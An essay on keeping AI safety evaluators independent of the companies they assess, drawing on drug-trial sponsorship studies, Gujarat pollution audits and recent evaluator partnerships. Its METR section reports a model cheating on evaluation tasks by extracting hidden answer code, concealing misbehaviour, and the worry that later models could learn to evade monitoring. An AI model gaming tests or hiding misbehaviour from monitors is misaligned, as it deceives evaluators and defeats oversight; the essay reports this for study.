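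The organisation can use simple cryptography to prove that it has not changed its test questions. Before testing, it adds a long random number to the text of the questions and publishes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the combined text. The random number prevents anyone from recovering the questions from the code. When the organisation retires the test, it publishes the questions and the random number so that anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches. It can do the same with a private report of a dangerous fault, to prove later that it had written the report by the time it published the code.

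A small open project has few secrets that a partner could expose, mainly unrepaired faults and components that the maintainers have agreed to hold back. A safety organisation with three employees can't afford a head of security to guard them, so it should keep as little of this material as possible, on as few computers as possible, and delete it once the maintainers have published it.

An organisation that also works with closed companies has a harder problem. Suppose one of its engineers reads training records at OpenAI, then spends the next few months writing safety changes for OpenCog. If an idea from those records ends up in OpenCog's code, every rival can copy it within a day, and nobody can take it back. OpenAI would have good reason to fear this even from an honest engineer, because people don't always remember where they learned something. The organisation should therefore use different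 staff for the two partners, require a gap of perhaps a year before anyone moves from the company to the open project, and publish the rule. OpenAI could then check that the rule was being followed by comparing the names on OpenCog's signed commits with its list of people it had let into its offices.

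## Protecting the independence of the safety work

A safety organisation can comply fully with its partnership agreement and still go easy on its partner. It might choose to test areas where the project does well, or understate a worrying result in its summary. This can happen without anyone lying, and the organisation's own staff may not notice it.

### Five pressures

At least five pressures can distort the work in this way. It helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

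Money is the most familiar threat to independence. An organisation that depends on a project's fees has a reason to choose questions the project will do well on and to describe the results favourably. Free computing and model access count as funding too, since the organisation would otherwise have to pay for them.

Fear of losing access affects even an organisation that takes no fees, because a closed company can stop inviting a critic. This fear would probably affect a report's tone, what it leaves out and how late it appears. One way to look for these effects is to compare what an organisation writes about its partners with what it writes about projects it can study without permission. For example, METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen from their public weights, so it had little access to lose by criticising them bluntly.

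If a company can block or cut reports, the published ones will be more favourable to it than the full set of originals, even when every assessor is scrupulous. The signs are missing passages and missing reports, and missing reports are much harder to spot.

People also move between safety organisations and the companies they assess. An assessor who hopes for a job at a company may soften criticism of it. One who used to work there may not think to question a method that former colleagues invented, or may be too eager to question it if they left on bad terms.

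Shared beliefs can also weaken independence. If everyone on a team already thinks that AGI is extremely dangerous, or that a particular company is more careful than the others, they will tend to interpret an ambiguous result in the same way and nobody will object. This is seldom visible in a single report, but it shows over several years if an organisation's conclusions never surprise people who know its staff.

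### Sponsors and drug trials

Medical researchers have studied how funding affects research for decades, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, published a review of the evidence by Lundh and colleagues in 2017. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

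In the table, a ratio of 1 would mean that sponsorship made no difference.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product appears to work | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The findings on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The authors' conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
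| The conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this finding, low for the studies' conclusions and very low for harms.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something those checks do not cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists possible sources that the reviewers considered, including how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data, selects results to report and words the conclusions. The last row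 of the table suggests that wording contributes to the bias. Somebody who checks only that an AI evaluator ran its tests competently could miss all of these sources, and would do better to compare the evaluator's summary with its results.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that the same psychiatric drug, in the same comparison, looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Comparing trials of the same drugs addresses the objection that companies may mainly sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to do well. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of three with other funding. Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 12% of the time, so the evidence for the effect comes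 from the full set of 509 published trials rather than from this example.

Oostrom found that publication bias explains an important part of the difference, so some unflattering trials were probably never published. She thinks pre-registration, in which researchers announce a trial and its main measure before they begin, may help. But publishing the plan may not be enough. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The figure was also 92% for trials with an industry employee among the authors, compared with 79% for the rest. This last comparison is some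 evidence that staff involvement matters as well as money, though companies may also assign their own people to the trials they are most confident about.

Sponsors also influence publication directly. Devji and Busse (2017) write in *Cochrane in CORR* that sponsor agreements that constrain academic authors' independence are common.

The existence of the effect probably carries over to AI, but I would be wary of carrying over its size.

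Sponsorship could bias AI evaluations more than it biases drug trials, because drug trials use control groups and standard outcomes, which leave a sponsor less room to influence the results. But most AI safety organisations exist because their founders were worried about AI, so they start out more willing to find fault than a company's contractor would be.

Even a ratio of 1.27 could matter a good deal. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and an impartial assessor clears 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. That assessor clears 55% of models, and a clearance should raise a reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 82%. A biased assessor who clears 1.27 times as many models would clear about 70% of them. If all the extra clearances go to dangerous models, a clearance should raise the reader's confidence only to 64%.

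### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The drug studies show the effects of sponsorship but offer little evidence on how to prevent them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to do so. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an auditor could lose the certificate for an inaccurate report.

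But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

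1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned more.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The result held when the researchers compared the same audit firms at plants under the old and new rules, so the firms were responding to the rules. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

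Duflo and her colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one achieved. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because an auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers without random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

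The diagnosis applies quite well to AI because it isn't specific to pollution. Auditors pleased the clients who chose and paid them, despite a reasonable-looking set of rules that included rotation and the threat of losing a licence. The solution is harder to copy, because Gujarat had a regulator that could close a plant, dozens of audit firms to assign, and an agreed way to measure pollution, so that a large gap between two readings was good evidence that somebody had cheated. AI evaluators often have no comparable way to measure what they are testing, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

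### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is stricter about money than most evaluators. Its income comes mainly from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free credit for the companies' models. Refusing fees makes hiring harder, because METR needs people who understand the latest safety research and could work at the companies instead. Its founder says in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with the companies for them.

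In June 2026 METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding software for tests and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating:

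| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Two honest assessors could thus look at the same data and differ by a factor of more than twenty. Repeat visits like those in Gujarat would catch an assessor who misreported the scores, but not one who picked the convenient scoring rule.

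METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR tested the model's abilities much more than its alignment, so it could say less about what the model might try to do.

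METR found one reason for reassurance about OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model cheated or concealed its misbehaviour, and METR reasoned that a company that catches such things would probably also catch something worse. It added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved less, since they could have learned to evade the monitoring. According to METR, nobody can rule this out with a test just before release. The reasoning is coherent, but it treats the model's bad behaviour as good news about the company. Readers have to trust METR's judgement to accept it, and an assessor friendly to OpenAI would have every reason to argue the same way.

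METR's financial independence did not give it control over publication. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had made a similar point in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it wrote that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything.

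This candour probably makes METR's account of the review more believable, but readers can't tell from it what would have happened to an alarming report. If OpenAI had blocked one, the public might never have known that METR had tested the model. Pre-registration would help, as it may in medicine. An evaluator could announce each test before it starts and give a date for the results, so that people would notice if a report failed to appear.

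A pilot at Google also shows that declining payment does not guarantee publication. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a sealed computing environment where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the weights. AVERI took no payment, and the public learned that the method works. However, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the results went to Google in confidence and that nobody published a safety score.

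### The firings at OpenAI

An outside assessor also depends on the company's own staff, who may have more to lose than the assessor. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into it.

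All three gave public accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed the access when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

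OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

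Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published what it thinks the three did. Wang's case partly supports OpenAI's claim that the matter involved more than METR. The two accounts may also overlap, since an employee could break a rule about confidential information while talking to METR in good faith.

In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which is part of the company's November pilot. The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which is much harder to check. An employee who is unsure what they are allowed to share will say less, and the assessor will not know what it has missed.

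METR declined to comment on the firings when NPR asked. That may have been ordinary discretion about another organisation's staff. But anyone who hoped to work with OpenAI again also had a reason to keep quiet, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains METR's silence.

A safety organisation can reduce the danger to its independence before the work begins. The company should write down what its contacts may share, so that they can prove they stayed within the rules. If the company later removes a contact, it should give its reasons to a neutral person both sides have chosen, who can judge them without making the employee's record public.

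### Evaluators' friends and beliefs

Other critics think the evaluators themselves are too close to the people they assess. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives hold this view. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long funded and staffed AI safety work.

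One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Joe Benton went straight from Anthropic to METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the same investigation for Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff page. METR responded that it takes no funding from the leading companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and people who have worked at the companies are well placed to evaluate models.

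METR's point about timing is a fair defence of the August report, but not of later ones. While Christiano sits on the board, the investigator should stay off METR's work on OpenAI. METR's stated policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, so this would be a small change.

The charge about effective altruism partly conflicts with the charge about companies. Friends at a company might make an evaluator too gentle, while a conviction that AI could destroy humanity might make the same evaluator too alarmed. METR's record does not obviously fit either description. In May it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not support the report's conclusion, and in June it found OpenAI's monitoring reassuring. However, two biases that cancelled each other out would also produce a mixed record.

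The critics have interests of their own. AI executives would be under examination themselves, and the White House favours letting the industry police itself. Their alternatives also have drawbacks. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review one another's models. Rivals would certainly look hard for faults, but they would also see each other's trade secrets. A contractor such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, has fewer ties to effective altruism but depends on pleasing its customers.

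A second team studying the same evidence would help more if it disagreed with the first about how great the danger is. One team could expect disaster and the other doubt it. Before examining the evidence, each could write down what finding would change its mind.

### Which remedy relieves which pressure

The table gives a rough judgement of five common remedies.

| Remedy | Money | Fear of losing access | Control over publication | Staff who move | Shared beliefs |
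|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside funding | Mostly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Several partner projects | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| A right to describe one's limits | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Random assignment with fixed pay | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Audits required by law | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Outside funding replaces company fees, but METR and AVERI still accept free use of companies' models. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, yet takes credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A foundation could buy these credits at the normal price, or the companies could give them to a common pool that someone else distributes. Good funding also helps to keep staff who might otherwise leave for a company. But it may worsen the problem of shared beliefs if all the donors belong to the same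 movement.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) proposes a network of independent institutes with their own computing power and stable funding from governments and philanthropy. Hatheway points out that groups with no relationship to an AI company often can't get full access to its models and training data. The institutes would therefore need a right of access as well as funding.

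Working with several projects makes it less costly to offend one of them, up to a point. Suppose an organisation has *k* equally important partners, a harsh report costs it the partner it criticised, and each of the others then drops it with probability *s*. On average it loses a share

(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)/*k*

of its access. With one partner, it loses everything. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with five companies, so it would lose 20% if the other four took no notice, but 44% if each had a 30% chance of leaving. METR's investigators admitted that this sort of worry affected some of their judgements in August, so *s* is probably not zero. The organisation could ask its partners to promise in advance that they will not end an agreement over what it writes about somebody else.

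When assessors have the right to describe the limits of their work, as Apollo Research does at OpenAI, readers can judge how much to trust their reports. But this right doesn't change the assessors' reasons to be lenient.

Random assignment deals with the most pressures, because a company that can't choose its assessor can't reward a lenient one. But it needs a large pool of assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, while OpenAI's pilot has four assessors with different specialities, and perhaps two or three organisations in the world could do Apollo's part well. For now, it would be more practical to let the company and a specialist agree on the main assessment, then pick at random which reports a second team will repeat. If each report has a 20% chance of being repeated, an assessor who writes five a year has about a two in three chance of having at least one repeated.

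Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers of leading models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary. Voluntary access rests only on the companies' goodwill, as Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi. The law improves on this because these developers will no longer be able to keep every auditor out.

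But the developer commissions the audit, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An auditor who no longer fears losing access may still worry about losing the client, and new firms may compete by being lenient. To avoid this, Brundage has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund or that the law could let "auditees pay but not select", according to MINT Research.

The Gujarat results favour combining the two and adding random repeat checks. A legal requirement would at least bring more auditors into the field, which would make random assignment easier later.

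### An open project with no money or secrets

This law would not apply to OpenCog, whose revenue is far below $500 million. Most of the pressures on assessors are weaker there anyway, because a small open project has no fees, well-paid jobs or private code to reward a friendly assessor with.

A safety organisation's independence can also suffer when it funds an AGI project. If SIAI had reviewed OpenCog's safety, it would have been judging a project that it had funded and its own Director of Research led. A funder wants to believe that a grant was well spent. An organisation that has funded an open project, or supplied it with an engineer, should therefore ask someone else to review that part of the work.

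Safety researchers also still have some fear of losing access, because the developers can stop answering questions, but this matters less than it would at a closed company. Friendship probably affects their independence more, because people who work on a small project meet at the same conferences for years, and it is unpleasant to tell a volunteer that ten years of work might be dangerous.

Reviewers can also become contributors within a week, with no job interview or cooling-off period. The organisation needs a rule that nobody reviews code they wrote or helped to design. The project's Git history makes it fairly easy to check who wrote the code.

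Of the pressures on a reviewer's independence, shared beliefs are the one that a project's openness reduces least. A reviewer who accepts the "Scary Idea" will consider OpenCog unsafe until proven safe, almost regardless of what the code contains. One who shares Goertzel's outlook will expect any danger to appear gradually and visibly, and so will see an early version as harmless. Either could write a sincere report without learning much from the system. The organisation should appoint one reviewer of each kind. Before they start, both should publish what they would expect to find if the other were right.

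If they still disagree at the end, a third person can download the same code and repeat their tests.

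## Signs of failure and how to end a partnership

Even with honest reviewers and a good agreement, a safety organisation can find after a year or two that it gives a project more than it gets back. This is easy to miss when it happens slowly. If a company cuts an assessor's access by a tenth every quarter, no single cut seems worth disputing, but after two years the assessor has only 43% of the original access. The organisation should decide before the work begins what will count as failure and when it will check. It should compare each change with the terms it signed, rather than with the previous quarter.

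### Five signs, with thresholds

The thresholds below are proposals for a one-year agreement, and both sides should adjust them before signing.

| Sign | What to count | Threshold | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings change nothing | Findings that led the project to change its system, safeguards or plans | Two or fewer of the first ten | Six months after the start |
| Access shrinks | Models, records and people on the signed list that assessors can still reach | A fifth of the list gone, or anything the main question depends on | Every three months |
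| Reports come out late or softened | Days past the agreed date, and conclusions changed without new evidence | 30 days, or one conclusion | On each report's due date |
| The project uses the partner's name in publicity | Statements that present the partnership as approval | One that the project has not corrected within a week | A week after each release |
| The project speeds up while safety work stands still | The project's rate of progress, and the agreed safety tasks it has finished | Progress up by half, with no more tasks finished than in the previous period | Every six months |

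To set the threshold for findings, suppose a good partner acts on half of all findings and a poor one on 14%, the share of significant findings for which the Belfer Center found a documented response. The good partner has about a 5% chance of acting on two or fewer of the first ten, and the poor one about an 85% chance. An organisation that expects fewer than ten findings in six months needs a later date, because three or four findings are too few to tell a good partner from a poor one.

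Even a good partner will probably cross a threshold by accident. With five signs, four checks on each and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. So the organisation shouldn't leave the first time a project crosses a threshold. It should object in writing, give the project until the next check to fix the problem, and leave if the same sign appears again then. The chance of two false alarms in a row on the same sign is under 4%.

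Softening is the hardest sign to see, because assessors may soften their own report before the company reads any of it, as METR's staff suspected they had in August. To catch this, each assessor could write a one-paragraph verdict before anyone at the project sees the draft, and somebody outside the team could compare these verdicts with the published report.

Reviews on fixed dates also work poorly for a fast project, so the partners could agree to halve the time between reviews whenever the company doubles its pace.

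Losing a contact at the project can also be a warning sign. When OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, METR lost its technical contact from the Hugging Face investigation. The Associated Press reports that Korbak and two colleagues who were also fired urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Whatever the reason for the firings, METR can check whether a new contact answers the same questions as fully. An agreement could give the project 30 days to appoint a replacement with the same authority. If it didn't, the organisation would treat that as a loss of access.

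### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Funders can learn a good deal from one completed partnership because the funder wrote down its reasons at the start. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

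Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped the partnership would make safety work more respectable and help it get to know leading researchers.

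Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, already advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and let OpenAI's staff review the announcement before publication.

Critics objected within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, said the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement from a respected safety funder. Open Philanthropy had itself noted that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, which makes it less likely that the grant sped OpenAI up much but strengthens Hoffman's argument.

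Open Philanthropy planned to review its partnership with OpenAI informally every year and more deeply after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and how far it still agreed with OpenAI's leaders. These were good questions, but Open Philanthropy did not say which answers would make it end the partnership. It doesn't seem to have published the deeper review either.

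Karnofsky stayed on the board for about a year and a half after the three years were up. In late 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife was helping to start a competitor. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, could find no exact date and no press release from the time. It therefore took most of a year for the conflict to end his term, although anyone who read the 2017 disclosures could have foreseen something like it. The agreement could have required a director to step down within a month of a close relative joining a rival. (Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic in January 2025, to work on its scaling policy among other things.)

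Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor, but OpenAI's (2021) announcement of her appointment doesn't mention him. One of Loeber's readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy was entitled to a seat for only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but not insisted on her. A funder that wants influence after its right to a seat expires has to settle who will fill the seat next.

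In November 2023 Toner was one of four directors who dismissed Sam Altman. She later testified to a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Click2Houston (2026). Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and described reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman soon returned, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

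Both women were testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer had argued, among other things, that Musk sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show whether the directors were right to distrust Altman.

Karnofsky, who held the OpenAI board seat that came with a $30 million grant, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that being part of OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents. He rejected the view that it was a negative force, though he called the matter "highly debatable". He did not name a decision that his presence had changed, but this is weak evidence that he changed nothing, because directors often can't discuss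 board meetings. That confidentiality is a good reason for a funder to agree beforehand on something its director may publish, such as a yearly list of the safety proposals the board adopted and rejected.

Later critics have argued that the grant made safety-minded people more willing to work at OpenAI and less willing to criticise it. If so, the endorsement probably mattered more than the money, though nobody has measured either effect. However, if the seat did pass to Toner, a safety-minded director cast one of the four votes that removed a chief executive. Few outside assessors will ever have that much power. But the board could not make the company's employees and investors accept its decision, which did not last.

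The clearest signs of trouble came after Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the same trial that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. In 2024 it disbanded both her AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team, which had worked on keeping AI under human control. Comparing progress and safety work every six months would have caught this, but Open Philanthropy no longer had a director at OpenAI to do so.

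### What leaving can undo

When an assessor leaves a closed company, the company loses a source of independent findings and perhaps some credibility. It keeps the tests, advice and methods the assessor supplied, and it can look for a more lenient replacement. Any faults it fixed because of the partnership stay fixed. The assessor loses access to the company's private records and usually still has to keep its secrets. The assessor can withdraw its endorsement, but it can't undo the hiring of people who joined the company because of that endorsement.

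An open project loses even less when a partnership ends. It keeps every method the organisation has published, and anyone may copy the project's code, so OpenCog could carry on when SIAI gradually withdrew. The organisation also loses little, since it can still read the code and criticise it in public.

Leaving can't reverse a release either. Suppose the maintainers publish a dangerous component, then ask everyone who downloaded it to delete it. If each person has a 95% chance of agreeing, there is a 36% chance that every copy disappears after 20 downloads, and about a one in 28,500 chance after 200. In practice the chances are lower, because the maintainers usually can't find everyone who has a copy.

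A safety organisation therefore has almost all of its leverage over an open project before each release. Under the draft agreement for a small open project, a hold on a release outlasts the agreement only if it is already in force. An organisation that wants to leave over a dangerous component should ask for the hold before giving notice, because it loses the right to one once it leaves.

The organisation also controls when it shares its own work. If a safety method would make the system noticeably more capable, the organisation should decide whether it trusts the project before sharing the method, because the project will still have it if the partnership ends.

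### Leaving loudly, leaving quietly or staying to object

Other evaluators gain the most when an organisation leaves publicly. They learn which terms failed and can ask for better ones, and a company that wants a replacement has to explain what went wrong. However, the organisation may lose its chance of returning, and other companies may become warier of letting evaluators in. METR's staff had this fear when they wrote about OpenAI. The limited evidence suggests that companies tolerate some public criticism. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and by August METR's staff were working inside the company. But leaving publicly is harsher than criticising a report, so this is only mildly reassuring.

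Karnofsky's resignation is a good example of leaving quietly. It presumably caused little offence, and people close to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, have since gained access to OpenAI in other ways. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) notes that the funder still finances Redwood Research, one of the two main groups OpenAI called in after the Hugging Face attack. Christiano, one of the two advisers Open Philanthropy named in 2017, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This doesn't show that a louder exit would have prevented such access.

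A quiet exit mainly harms the next partner, who may accept the same bad terms without knowing that somebody has already tried them. Outsiders may also take silence for satisfaction. Fortune (2024) reports that few of the safety staff who left OpenAI that year spoke up, apart from Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team. An important reason was a clause under which former employees could lose their shares if they disparaged the company. A safety organisation should never sign such a clause, and its agreement should at least let it tell other evaluators in private why it left.

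Staying to object makes most sense for someone who would lose real power by leaving. Bengio has urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, but a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would give up more influence than most employees. The committee can require fixes or delays before a model's release, according to Inside Philanthropy. Christiano sits on it, though the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the operating company's separate board. If he resigned in protest, he would draw attention once but would no longer have a say over later releases.

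An assessor with no such power has less reason to stay, unless it can object in public. Apollo Research has done this at OpenAI, and other evaluators can now cite its complaints in their own negotiations. Private objections preserve access just as well, but they don't help other evaluators, who see a respected organisation still working with the developer and may conclude that the terms are acceptable.

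Most organisations should probably stay and object publicly the first time a project crosses a threshold, then leave if it has not put things right by the next check. The organisation should then publish a short note with the threshold, the dates and the project's reply. The note is less likely to look like a personal attack because the project agreed to the threshold at the start, and it lets other companies see exactly what would make an evaluator leave. The organisation should leave at once if the project has knowingly deceived it, because it could no longer trust the evidence it stayed to collect.

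With an open project, the note also needs to be careful about detail. It can safely describe how the maintainers broke their promises, but explaining exactly how a released component could cause harm may prompt readers to download it immediately.
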